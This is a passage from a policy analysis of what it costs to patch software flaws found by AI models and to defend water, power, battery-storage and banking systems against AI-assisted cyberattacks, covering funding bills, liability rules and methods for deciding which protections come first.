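Evidence from 2026 mostly narrows the estimate of the middle input. Bun took about 147,000 tokens per line at an average of $2.10 per million, which was low because over 90% of the tokens were text that Claude had already processed, and Anthropic charges less for those. OpenAI's October scan of the Linux kernel cost about $1.2 million, not including any repairs. That is about 3 cents a line if the scan covered all of the kernel's roughly 40 million lines.

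| Code covered | AI cost at 3 cents a line (Linux scan) | AI cost at 31 cents a line (Bun rewrite) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million lines | $3 million | $31 million |
| 1 billion lines | $30 million | $310 million |
| 10 billion lines | $300 million | $3.1 billion |
| 100 billion lines | $3 billion | $31 billion |

For the middle case of 3.2 billion lines, using AI would now cost between $100 million and $1 billion, somewhat less than Niplav's median. That covers one scan, which may need repeating with each new generation of models.

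### What the estimates leave out

Niplav acknowledges that the estimate leaves out the people who would run the project and review its work, and the computers for testing. Pesoli and colleagues offer a way to count most of these costs. They divide the cost of a fix into producing a report, checking that the flaw is real, showing how serious it is, preparing a repair, and getting the maintainer to review and release it.

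Suppose AI writes 1,000 reports of software flaws at $20 each, and 300 of them describe real flaws. Checking each report takes one hour. For each real flaw, preparing a fix takes six hours and the maintainer's review takes four. If all this labor is paid at $100 an hour, it costs $400,000, while the AI costs $20,000. Each fix therefore costs $1,400, and making the AI free would lower that by only $67, or about 5%.

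At that ratio, patching the middle case of 3.2 billion lines would cost around $2 billion, including $100 million for AI. Rewriting needs more AI but less labour per dollar of AI. If staff cost a little over twice as much as tokens, as they would in the Great Refactor at Bun's prices, rewriting the same code would cost about $3 billion. These rough figures suggest that labour costs would matter more than any likely change in AI prices.

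Maintainers' time may be hard to buy, even with ample funding. According to Willison, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, said in April 2026 that he was spending hours a day on security reports, many of them very good. A grant can pay someone to help him, but a newcomer needs time to learn the code and earn the maintainers' trust.

Repairs can fail or create new flaws, so they also need testing. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* describes 6,480 attempts by AI models to patch recently disclosed flaws. The company, which sells password software, had expected more than 67% to close every known route of attack without breaking anything, but the success rate was substantially lower. AI systems did better in DARPA's contest, where they patched about 80% of the planted flaws they had found. The 1Password study's harder targets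 and stricter definition of success may explain the difference.

The estimates also include little of the cost of installing patches. IFP reports that hospital equipment takes an average of 491 days to receive critical security updates. Patchlight would help by paying for better tools, but operators would still have to take equipment out of service to install the updates.

Some code will never receive the fix. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, for copies of a single flawed pattern and reported them to the owners, who fixed only 14%. The pattern was so common that several popular language models had learned it and could repeat it in new programs. Old routers and controllers whose makers have closed won't receive fixes either. Niplav also lists flaws in processors, where a software fix may slow the machine down and a full repair may mean replacing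 it.

Some people doubt that fixing shared software is worth this much. *March April 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a newsletter, argued that open-source software was already fairly secure, citing curl, which had 23 published vulnerabilities in 2023 and 18 in 2024. That may still be true of curl, but it looks too optimistic for software in general after OpenAI's scan found so many flaws in Linux. A programme costing $2 billion to $3 billion would pay for itself if it had a 20% to 30% chance of preventing one attack as costly as NotPetya.

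### Money committed so far

Most of the new money comes as credits for using AI models. When Project Glasswing began in April 2026, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for its models. It also donated $2.5 million to two open-source security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, according to *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026). The credits were worth up to 25 times the donations, and they went to large companies as well as open-source projects. At the Great Refactor's rates, the $4 million in donations would pay for 14 engineers for a year. Anthropic's later $35 million fund for open-source security would pay for about 125 if all of it went on salaries.

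Other efforts supply people directly. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which the security company's experts sort through AI findings and help maintainers repair their code. The programme covered 19 projects in its first week, including curl and Python, and more than 30 had joined by late June. The experts relieve maintainers of work that credits alone would increase, but 30 projects are a tiny fraction of the software in use.

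These sums are large by past standards. According to IFP, Alpha-Omega's earlier funding was in the low millions of dollars, and Niplav thought it notable that Google gave $600,000 for automated testing of open-source code. Governments have spent more, but not always on security. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, launched in 2021, has supported the maintainers of Log4j. The EU's Next Generation Internet programme has put about €340 million into open-source software of all kinds. Just before AI began to find flaws faster than volunteers could fix them, the programme's spending fell from €250 million in 2018–2020 to €27 million in 2023–2025.

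## What would it cost to protect operators, and who pays?

Protecting American drinking water from the kinds of attack seen so far might cost about $2.5 billion up front and $1.5 billion a year to maintain. Large power companies and banks already spend heavily on security and can pass the cost on to customers. Small public operators often can't, and the main US grant programme that helps them has no new money.

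Even if someone else pays to repair the software that operators share, operators still have to pay to install the repairs, separate their networks and employ people who notice intruders. The figures in the table can't be added up because they cover such different things.

| What is protected | One-off cost | Yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drinking water | About $2.5 billion | About $1.5 billion | Illustrative calculation below |
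| Texas grid batteries | $0.8–2.8 billion | – | A company that sells risk assessments |
| British grid batteries | £0.4–1 billion | – | The same company |
| EU companies under the NIS2 security law | – | Up to 12% or 22% more than they spent before, in the first years | European Commission, 2020 |
| One large US bank | – | $600 million to over $1 billion | Two banks' own statements, 2019 and 2021 |

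### Water

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. CyberScoop's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026) counts roughly 450 large ones, 4,500 medium ones and 45,000 that serve 3,300 people or fewer. It says about 80% of water systems lack basic security. After the summer's attacks on water companies, two Democratic senators proposed $600 million a year for water cybersecurity, or about $12,000 per system.

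The true figure for drinking water is half that, or $6,000 per system on average. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026) lists $300 million for drinking water and $300 million for wastewater. The average could be lower still, because the U.S. Senate's *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026) would open the drinking water fund to all "public water systems", a legal category that includes schools and campsites with their own wells. If the fund were divided among all of the roughly 150,000 public water systems, each would get $2,000.

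The median American information security analyst earned about $125,000 in 2024. With benefits and payroll taxes, an employer probably pays around $180,000. The $12,000 would cover a fifteenth of an analyst's time, and the $6,000 a thirtieth. Neither is enough for a waterworks to hire anyone, but 30 waterworks paying $6,000 each could share one analyst, who could spend about eight working days a year on each.

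Sharing also suits small utilities. They typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several jobs and rely on contractors (MeriTalk, 2026). Philip Stupak, a former White House cyber official, recommends shared services and points to a Texas scheme in which university-based centres help organisations that have no security staff and give students practical experience.

The next table roughly estimates what the whole sector needs. It assumes that a small system needs $10,000 of initial work, such as taking controllers off the internet and setting up backups, and a thirtieth of a specialist's time after that. Medium systems get one specialist each and large systems five. Doubling the assumed costs per system would double the totals.

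| Size | Systems | One-off cost each | Yearly cost each | One-off total | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 45,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 | $450 million | $270 million |
| Medium | 4,500 | $250,000 | $180,000 | $1.1 billion | $810 million |
| Large | 450 | $2 million | $900,000 | $900 million | $405 million |
| All | About 50,000 | – | – | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

The yearly total is less than $5 per American. But if every system had to pay for its own specialist, smaller systems would pay far more per person. A city utility with a million customers would pay 18 cents for each, a town of 3,300 would pay $55, and a village of 300 would pay $600.

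The Senate bill would provide $300 million a year for drinking water from 2027 to 2032, or $1.8 billion in all. On these assumptions, small systems would need about $2.1 billion over those six years. The bill would therefore cover most of their need if nearly all the money went to them and they shared staff, but it would help them little if states spread the money evenly.

### Power

Companies that run the American high-voltage grid have to meet federal security standards. FERC, the federal energy regulator, publishes a cost estimate with each new standard, but the estimate mainly covers the hours staff spend on records and reports. It leaves out most equipment costs, so adding up these estimates would not give the cost of a secure grid.

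The European Commission made a broader estimate in 2020, when it proposed NIS2, a law that sets security duties for energy, transport, water, health care and other sectors. It expected companies covered by the previous law, including major electricity companies, to raise their security spending by up to 12% in the first years, and newly covered companies to raise theirs by up to 22%. For a grid company with a million customers and a €10 million security budget, a 12% increase would cost €1.20 per customer.

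The Commission made this forecast before attackers had AI agents. It estimates the cost of complying with a law, but an operator could comply and still have controllers it can't patch.

### The Texas battery study

Grid batteries store electricity and release it within seconds when supply falls short. An August 2026 study by Centrii, a London company that helps energy companies assess cyber risk, estimated that an attack on Texas's batteries would cause $12 billion to $65 billion in damage. According to Batteries International's *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as ‘billion-dollar-blackouts’ loom* (2026), Centrii estimates it would cost $800 million to $2.8 billion to bring the batteries up to the second security level of IEC 62443, an international standard for industrial control systems.

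Protection breaks even when the damage it prevents, multiplied by the chance that the attack would otherwise have happened, equals its cost:

Break-even probability = cost of protection ÷ damage prevented

| | Damage of $12 billion | Damage of $65 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Protection costs $0.8 billion | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Protection costs $2.8 billion | 23.3% | 4.3% |

So the spending is worthwhile if the attack it averts had more than a minimum chance of happening while the protection lasts, which is between 1% and 23% depending on which estimates are right. If the protection lasts ten years, that minimum is between 0.1% and 2.6% a year.

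This assumes that the protection always works, which Centrii doesn't claim. In a press release on Newswire, it estimates the chance of a major attack on battery storage by 2031 at 92% under average security practices, 78% with voluntary improvements, and 61% with compulsory certification and regular drills. If the drop from 92% to 61% applied to the Texas attack, it would avert at least $3.7 billion in expected damage, more than the highest cost estimate.

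But the 92% is hard to believe. It implies about a 40% chance each year of something that has never happened. Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* points out that the model's results largely reflect Centrii's assumed inputs, including a 15% annual gain in attackers' ability. The study also gives two estimates, about a hundredfold apart, of how many batteries an attacker would need to control, and doesn't reconcile them. And the 92% covers any attack that affects at least a million people, including attacks much smaller than the Texas scenario, which could affect 30 million.

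If the Texas attack instead has a 5% chance of happening by 2031 and certification halves that chance, the expected saving would be $0.3 billion to $1.6 billion. Certification would then pay for itself only if it was cheap and the damage was high. There is still a good case for some protection, because operators can start with the cheapest measures and certification would keep helping after 2031.

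Centrii has an obvious interest in persuading battery owners to spend more, and it presents its British figures in a way that favours spending. SecurityBrief UK reports a possible return of five to 25 times the money spent, based on damage of £2 billion to £10 billion and protection costs of £400 million to £1 billion. But that return uses only the £400 million cost, and at £1 billion it falls to between two and ten times. Both ranges assume that the attack would certainly have happened.

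### Banks

Banks spend far more on cybersecurity than water companies do. JPMorgan Chase said in 2019 that it spent almost $600 million a year and had more than 3,000 people working on it. In 2021 Bank of America's chief executive said his bank spent over $1 billion. JPMorgan alone was therefore spending as much in 2019 as the Senate bill would provide for all American water and wastewater systems. These sums are what banks choose to spend, which could be more or less than they need.

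The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It requires them to manage computer risks, test their defences, report serious incidents and keep track of their technology suppliers. In its 2020 proposal, the European Commission gave no total for the one-off costs, which it said were difficult to quantify because companies' existing systems vary so much. It expected them to be modest for large companies that had already invested.

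Governments mostly supervise banks' security rather than pay for it. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that a Senate spending bill would give the US Treasury $59 million for the department's own cybersecurity. The senators also want the Treasury to brief them on the risk that AI models will exploit zero-days at financial institutions.

### Why operators spend too little

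A company that decides how much to spend on security usually considers its own losses, and an attack on infrastructure mostly hurts other people. Energy-Storage.news' *Single 100MW BESS outage could cause a US$1.2 million monthly loss* (2025) reports what its title says about the owner of one large battery. The estimate comes from the same Dragos and Brattle Group work, supported by the battery supplier Fluence, as the figure of nearly $39 million a day for a blackout affecting 100,000 customers. One day of that blackout would cost society more than 30 times what the owner loses in a month. (Energy Central describes the $1.2 million as the loss from a single four-hour outage, but that would mean electricity worth $3,000 per megawatt-hour, many times the usual price.)

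Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting professors, published the standard model of this decision in 2002. In a simplified form, v is the chance of a successful attack if the company spends nothing extra, L is the loss from the attack, z is the amount spent, and S(z) is the chance that remains after spending it. The company chooses z to make this as large as possible:

Net benefit = (v − S(z)) × L − z

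Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before and that no amount of money removes the risk completely. They also treat the loss as fixed and assume the company cares only about the average result. For the two families of S(z) they studied, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss v × L.

The 37% is a ceiling, and the best amount is often much lower. However, in 2006 Jan Willemson constructed a case that meets the model's assumptions but in which the best amount reaches 50%. The model also leaves out attackers who respond to a company's defences by changing their methods or choosing a weaker target.

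Take a hypothetical power company with a 10% chance of a successful attack next year. The attack would cost the company $10 million and society $160 million, including the company's own loss. The remaining chance is:

S(z) = 10% ÷ (1 + z ÷ $40,000)

The first $40,000 halves the risk to 5%, and halving it again takes another $80,000.

| | Best for the company | Best for society |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $160,000 | $760,000 |
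| Remaining chance of a successful attack | 2% | 0.5% |
| Company's spending plus its expected loss | $360,000 | $810,000 |
| Spending plus society's expected loss | $3.36 million | $1.56 million |

The extra $600,000 would reduce society's expected losses by $2.4 million but the company's by only $150,000. A company that looked after its owners' money would refuse to spend it even if it understood the risk perfectly, so better information alone won't close the gap.

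The best level of spending for society is 76% of the company's own expected loss of $1 million, well above the 37% ceiling. An operator that treated that ceiling as a sensible limit would be badly underprotected. In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the model to losses that fall on others. They found that these losses can justify extra spending of up to 37% of their expected value, which in this example would allow far more than $600,000.

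If AI doubled the initial chance of a successful attack to 20%, the company would raise its spending to about $240,000, but the best amount for society would rise to about $1.1 million. The gap would grow from $600,000 to about $850,000.

The model also explains why some operators spend nothing. A small waterworks with a 10% chance of a $300,000 loss has an expected loss of $30,000. With the same S(z), the first dollar it spent on security would reduce that expected loss by only 75 cents.

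### How much public money is available

American public funding falls well short of these needs, and Congress has yet to fund much of what politicians have promised. It usually authorises a programme in one law and decides how much to give it in another, so a bill that authorises $300 million may lead to no spending.

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, created in 2021, has been the main federal source of cybersecurity funding for towns, schools and local utilities. States must pass at least 80% of their grants to local government services. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Cyber Grants for States Are Authorized but Unfunded, Officials Say* (2026) reported in March that Congress was renewing the programme without new appropriations. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued for $2 billion over three to four years.

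State and local governments have asked for less; in June their associations requested $300 million a year, according to SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026). *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that state technology chiefs made restoring the programme their top request to Congress in September. Officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for its renewal in November, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

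The table gives the latest recorded step for each of the main American proposals.

| Proposal | Money | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Water Cyber Shield Act | $600 million a year | Introduced in the Senate on 7 August and sent to committee |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | $100 million for 2027–2031 | Introduced in the House on 21 September |
| Renewal of the state and local grants to 2033 | $300 million a year requested | Bills introduced in both houses by June |
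| Restoring federal money for the states' threat-sharing centre | – | Introduced in the Senate by June |
| Senate committee's water infrastructure bill | Over $35 billion in four years, mostly for other purposes | Introduced on 13 July |
| Water Cybersecurity Enhancement Act | Grants and technical help | Introduced in the Senate in May 2025 |

The Water Cyber Shield Act offers operators the most money but attaches the most controversial condition. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would set mandatory security standards for water systems, with lighter ones allowed for small operators or low-risk systems. Inspectors would visit a sample each year. Republicans and the industry have long fought such standards, according to *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026). The U.S. Senate sent the bill to its Environment and Public Works Committee,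 which had introduced its own water bill a month earlier.

The American Water Works Association, which represents utilities, says that committee's bill includes two cybersecurity programmes it had asked for (AWWA, 2026). The bill authorises an average of almost $9 billion a year for water infrastructure, so $600 million a year would be about 7% of that. *Cotton, Gallego Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen America’s Water Infrastructure* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025) describes the Water Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which has support from both parties and relies on assistance.

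The AI Cyber Defense Act would pay for infrastructure operators to use frontier AI models. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, would run the scheme and give priority to small, rural, non-profit and publicly owned organisations. The bill's sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, says many communities can't afford the AI tokens they need (Starks, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*, 2026). The bill's $100 million comes to $20 million a year, which would buy about 119,000 runs at $168 each, the cost of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest simulated network. That is more than two runs a year for every community water system. Most of these systems would have more trouble finding someone to act on the results, so the bill's technical assistance may be more valuable than the tokens.

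Project Watershed 250, a smaller scheme that the White House and Texas launched on 31 August, gives Texas water utilities free security assessments, help with repairs and defensive tools for six months. Sabin reports in *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (2026) that 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, are providing the services, and that the results will help decide whether to expand the scheme to other states. Starks reports criticism that the companies take part voluntarily and that the scheme has no significant budget. The free help can fix an exposed controller, but someone has to keep it secure after the six months end.

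The federal agencies that would provide lasting help have less money. The Trump administration has significantly cut CISA's funding, according to Starks. Its budget proposal for 2026 sought to cut nearly $500 million from CISA, which had been receiving just under $3 billion a year. In October CISA published a strategy committing it to help operators modernise their OT.

The Energy Department's security office, which helps protect the power grid, received $200 million in 2025 and $190 million in 2026. The administration wants to cut this by 16% in 2027, to just over $160 million, and shift research from traditional cybersecurity to AI. MeriTalk gives these budgets in thousands of dollars instead of millions, evidently by mistake. The department has much more to spend on the grid in general. T&D World's *DOE Announces $967 Million in Grid Resilience Funding* describes grants six times as large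 as the office's proposed budget, though they aren't specifically for cybersecurity.

Congress had not settled the 2027 budgets when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its last five spending bills on 16 November. Existing funding runs out on 11 December, and Neenan (2026) says Congress may have to pass a temporary measure instead of full-year budgets. Temporary measures generally continue existing spending, so they rarely help a programme that needs new money.

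### Europe and Britain

European law puts most of the cost on operators and manufacturers. Under NIS2, the most important operators face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. EU member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and many missed the deadline. DORA didn't have to be written into national law, so it took effect for financial companies across the EU on the same date.

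The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers companies that sell software and connected devices. Most of its requirements apply from December 2027. Manufacturers will have to ship products with secure settings and provide security updates, generally for at least five years. These rules would address some of the weaknesses in the supermarkets' refrigeration controllers, but only in new products. A factory may keep a controller for 15 years and could still be without updates for most of that time.

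Britain banned universal default passwords on consumer devices in 2024, but the ban doesn't cover industrial equipment. In November 2025 the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends security duties to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. The bill sets maximum fines of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. In January 2026 the government announced more than £210 million to protect its own services. Taxpayers fund those services, so they pay for both prevention and repairs, as the attack on the benefits department showed.

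### Who should pay

Compulsory standards make the most sense for operators that can raise the money. They close the gap in the Gordon–Loeb example by making the company spend the amount that is best for society, and they stop a careless company from undercutting a careful one. Colin Ahern, New York State's security director, makes this argument about telecoms companies, which resist security upgrades that slow their networks. But a regulator can check documents more easily than security, so an operator may spend its budget on passing inspections. A standard written today also may not suit the attacks of 2028.

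Regulated utilities can usually recover the cost through customers' bills. This is fair in that customers are the ones who would lose power or water, but it hits poor households hardest because they spend a larger share of their income on utilities. A utility could also collect the money without buying much security. Britain's energy regulator has dealt with this by giving network companies some cybersecurity money that they have to return if they don't use it. Since 2023, FERC has let American utilities earn a return on some voluntary security investments, which encourages them to spend but doesn't guarantee that they spend well.

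Standards would help the smallest operators much less without funding. In 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. States and the industry challenged its authority, and the EPA withdrew the instruction, as MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Would Expand EPA’s Cyber Authority Over Water Systems* recounts. After the 2026 attacks, the industry association asked Congress for money to invest in security. The industry has a financial interest in getting that money, but a village of 300 can't pay $180,000 a year for a specialist.

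New York combines rules with grants. In March 2026 it became the first state to set detailed minimum security rules for water systems. The requirements depend on an operator's size. Full-time civil servants help operators meet them, and the state has set up a grant fund. This seems better than rules or grants alone, though it is too new to have shown results.

A large utility may use a grant to buy something it would have bought anyway. Requiring a local contribution discourages that, but also shuts out the places with the least money. Ann Cleaveland of the University of California, Berkeley says small organisations often receive a single assessment and then have to manage alone. It would therefore be better to guarantee a shared specialist's salary for six years than to spend the same amount on equipment in the first year. Companies could contribute too. Participants at an October conference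 covered by MeriTalk suggested giving data centre owners incentives to help pay for security at the small waterworks that supply their cooling water.

Making software companies liable for damage would shift some of the cost to those best able to prevent it. At present, the victim of an attack usually bears the legal risk. Surnow notes that government bodies sued Change Healthcare after criminals attacked it in 2024, while SolarWinds escaped liability for a 2020 attack that spread through its software. She suggests that software makers could be held liable for insecure products, as carmakers are for unsafe cars. Companies would charge more for their software, but one company that removes a default password spares thousands of customers from changing it themselves.

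Deciding what counts as insecure is difficult because all large programs have flaws. A company that had to pay for every flaw might stop selling to power stations and hospitals, where the possible damage is greatest. A narrower rule could hold makers responsible for failures that are easy to avoid, such as shipping the same password with every device or ignoring a reported flaw. It would also need to exempt volunteers, who could not pay damages and might stop publishing their code.

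From 9 December 2026, EU countries must treat software as a product whose maker can be liable even if it wasn't negligent. The new rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. They cover injuries to people and damage to private property and private data, so a patient harmed when a hospital device failed might have a claim. A power company that lost revenue would still have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

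It is even less settled whether an AI company should pay when someone uses its model in an attack. Surnow compares the question to American gun law, which generally protects gun makers from claims over shootings unless they knowingly broke the rules on sales. By that logic, an AI company could be liable if it gave a dangerous model to customers it was supposed to exclude, but the comparison works only if the government first decides who may have access. It also works badly for open-weight models, because their makers don't know who is using them and may be outside the jurisdiction of courts in the victim's country.

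## What should be protected first?

Most operators should start by taking control equipment off the open internet and practising how to run and restore their services without it. Both steps are fairly cheap, and neither requires predicting which flaw an attacker will use. The order of later steps depends on what an operator has already done, what it could lose and who is likely to attack it.

### A rule for ranking

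An operator with a limited budget can rank measures by how much expected loss each prevents for every dollar it costs:

Value per dollar = reduction in probability × loss ÷ cost

A $50,000 measure that cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million attack from 3% to 2% prevents $100,000 of expected loss, or $2 for every dollar spent. A measure pays for itself if it prevents more than $1 of expected loss per dollar spent. If a measure makes an attack less damaging but no less likely, its return per dollar is the probability of the attack times the reduction in loss, divided by the measure's cost.

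A hypothetical utility has a 10% chance each year of an attack that stops its service. Such an attack would cost the utility and its customers $10 million, so the expected loss is $1 million a year.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Effect | Expected loss prevented | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take control equipment off the internet | $20,000 | Removes 40% of the chance | $400,000 | $20 |
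| Manual backup and recovery | $100,000 | Cuts the loss by 60% | $600,000 | $6 |
| Segmentation | $150,000 | Removes 30% of the chance | $300,000 | $2 |
| Faster patching | $200,000 | Removes 15% of the chance | $150,000 | $0.75 |

These figures assume that the utility takes only one measure, but each measure leaves less loss for the next one to prevent. Once the utility has disconnected its equipment and prepared to recover, its expected loss falls to $240,000 a year. Segmentation would then prevent $72,000 of that for $150,000, or 48 cents per dollar spent. It would pay for itself only if the attack would have cost at least about $21 million before the utility took the other two measures.

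The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the new value per dollar.

| Change to the example | Off the internet | Recovery | Segmentation | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $6 | $2 | $0.75 |
| The equipment is already off the internet | – | $3.60 | $1.20 | $0.45 |
| Patching is automatic: it costs $50,000 and removes 60% of the chance | $20 | $6 | $2 | $12 |
| Staff can't run the service by hand, so recovery cuts the loss by only 10% | $20 | $1 | $2 | $0.75 |
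| The attacker already has stolen accounts, so disconnection and patching each remove only 5% of the chance | $2.50 | $6 | $2 | $0.25 |
| An attack is twice as likely | $40 | $12 | $4 | $1.50 |

Patching moves from last place to second if the operator can install updates automatically, as many offices and websites can. If an intruder is already inside, recovery comes first. Doubling the chance of an attack doubles every figure but doesn't change the order. An operator can therefore decide what to do first without knowing how likely an attack is, though it needs an estimate of that chance to decide when to stop spending. A government deciding which operators to protect first also needs those estimates, because operators face different attackers and different losses.

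The effect of each measure is hard to estimate. Microsoft reports that 12% of intrusions begin at exposed remote services, and it considers reducing exposure one of the most effective steps an infrastructure operator can take. If disconnection removed only 12% of the invented utility's risk, it would be worth $6 per dollar spent, the same as recovery. But Microsoft's figure includes organisations with nothing exposed. A waterworks whose controllers accept logins from anywhere would probably gain much more from disconnecting them.

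CISA recommends several of these measures against AI tools such as ARTEX. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that by November the agency had responded to numerous incidents involving such tools, including some at critical infrastructure organisations. CISA advises operators to limit what they connect to the internet, patch effectively, segment their networks, use phishing-resistant login methods, and give each account only the access it needs. It wants organisations to combine all of these measures, so its advice is of little help to a utility that can afford only one or two this year.

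Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems would go further and remove every connection, account and feature that people don't need for their jobs. Like Murphy and Stone, he thinks AI ends the protection that many organisations got from a shortage of skilled attackers. Removing features also leaves less to patch in OT.

### Choosing by likelihood of exploitation

Researchers publish tens of thousands of software flaws a year, and attackers use only a small fraction of them. CISA lists the flaws that attackers have exploited in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. It adds a flaw only when there is reliable evidence of exploitation, an official identifying number and a clear remedy, such as a patch. In 2021 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix the listed flaws by set deadlines. Other organisations can follow the list voluntarily.

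The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that attackers will try to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days, based on past attacks and on clues such as published exploit code. In 2023 FIRST, the association of incident response teams that publishes EPSS, compared it with the common practice of patching every flaw with a high severity score. Patching by severity meant fixing about 57% of all flaws and covered 82% of those that attackers went on to exploit. Patching only flaws with an EPSS score of at least 10% meant fixing under 3% of all flaws and covered 63% of the exploited ones, so an organisation could cover about three-quarters as many exploited flaws with about a twentieth of the patching.

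That is a large saving for an office network, but it's less useful at a power station. EPSS estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw somewhere. A flaw in a popular program may score close to 100% even though a particular controller running that program is isolated and almost safe. Neither EPSS nor the CISA list accounts for what the affected machine does, so a flaw in a print server can outrank one in a turbine controller.

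Both tools also miss attacks that don't use a known flaw. Most flaw databases don't list default passwords, which let attackers into equipment in Poland and refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. Volt Typhoon mostly used stolen accounts. CISA can list a flaw only after someone has exploited it, and a tool like exploit_agent leaves little time between a patch and the first attack. The identifying numbers for flaws come from a shared database called CVE. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026) reports that experts at a March conference described the database as buckling under AI-driven threats, old technology and funding disputes.

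### Choosing by consequence

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method that starts from the damage. Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering has four steps:

1. **Consequence prioritisation.** Managers and engineers list the events that would stop the organisation from doing its essential work. They score each by factors such as how many people it would affect, how long it would last, and whether it would endanger lives. They assume that a capable attacker can get in.
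2. **System-of-systems analysis.** The team maps everything involved in the worst events, including equipment, software, suppliers, staff and documents.
3. **Consequence-based targeting.** The team takes the attacker's point of view and works out what access and information someone would need to cause each event.
4. **Mitigations and protections.** Engineers make the event physically impossible if they can. Otherwise they make it harder to cause, easier to detect or quicker to recover from.

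One of the worst events at a water plant might be a dangerous overdose of a treatment chemical. Better passwords and monitoring would make an overdose less likely, but a dosing pump too small to deliver a harmful amount would prevent it even if an attacker fully controlled the computers.

That protection doesn't weaken when AI models improve. Micah Steffenson, who manages research at the laboratory, compares ordinary cyber defence to a treadmill that AI has sped up. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, he argues that a one-time redesign looks cheaper as monitoring and incident response become more expensive. This is plausible for a few catastrophic events, but he gives no cost figures or results, and he has a professional interest in the method.

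A full analysis takes engineers and security specialists away from other work, and a waterworks with one to three technical employees can't spare them. The team can protect only against events it thinks of. Each operator also ranks its own worst events, so it may overlook a shared component that would do modest harm at each of 500 operators on the same day. Because the method gives little weight to probability, an operator could spend its whole budget preventing a very unlikely disaster while criminals encrypt its billing system every other year.

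### Choosing by the adversary's aims

A government preparing for war might instead protect whatever its enemy most wants to disrupt. Mark Montgomery, as reported by Broadband Breakfast, says Chinese attackers who broke into American transport networks concentrated on 20,000 miles of rail, 69 airfields and 18 seaports that the United States publicly identifies as essential for moving its forces, and bypassed hundreds of less important sites. He says that on the railways they targeted the networks at junctions, many of which are run by small companies.

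A small junction operator would rank low under the other two methods, because its software flaws may be ordinary and an outage would cost the company little. But a delay at the junction could hold up an army. Considering the adversary's aims helps identify this risk, which the operator can't see from its own accounts.

CISA uses this approach in CI Fortify, guidance it published in May 2026 for operators facing a geopolitical crisis. The guidance tells operators to identify critical customers, such as nearby military bases, and plan to keep supplying them. POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* says CISA also gives priority to infrastructure the military depends on when it assesses operators. An electricity company can restore power to a base before a shopping centre. Cybersecurity Dive reports that acting CISA director Nick Andersen acknowledged that the water sector generally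 can't favour one customer over another in this way.

This method works only against an adversary whose aims are known and stable. It is little help against criminals, activists or worms. France says an Iranian military unit attacked supermarket freezers, which few planners who studied military logistics would have made a high priority for protection. A capable state can also see which sites its enemy has hardened and switch to others.

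Combining the three methods would work better than using any one alone. An operator can use the consequence method to choose a few events it can't tolerate, then check whether a likely attacker would want to cause them. It can use the exploitation lists to decide which of its remaining flaws to patch this week.

### Finance, water and the grid

Sectors differ in how much they already spend on security and how far a failure would spread. Their priority depends on what the next dollar would achieve in each, so the sector with the most to lose isn't automatically the best place to spend it.

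| Sector | Money for security | How damage spreads | Good use of extra money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Plentiful at large banks | Quickly, through payments and shared suppliers | Securing suppliers; restoring payments and records |
| Water | Scarce at most of about 50,000 systems | Mostly local, but many systems have similar weaknesses | Taking controllers off the internet; shared specialists; manual operation |
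| Electricity | Uneven | Across regions and into other sectors | Physical limits on damage; spare equipment; restart drills |

A bank that spends $1 billion a year on cybersecurity has probably taken the cheapest precautions already, and another $10 million would add 1% to that budget. The same sum would pay for $10,000 of initial work at each of 1,000 small waterworks. The waterworks will probably gain more from the money unless the bank has found an unusually good use for it.

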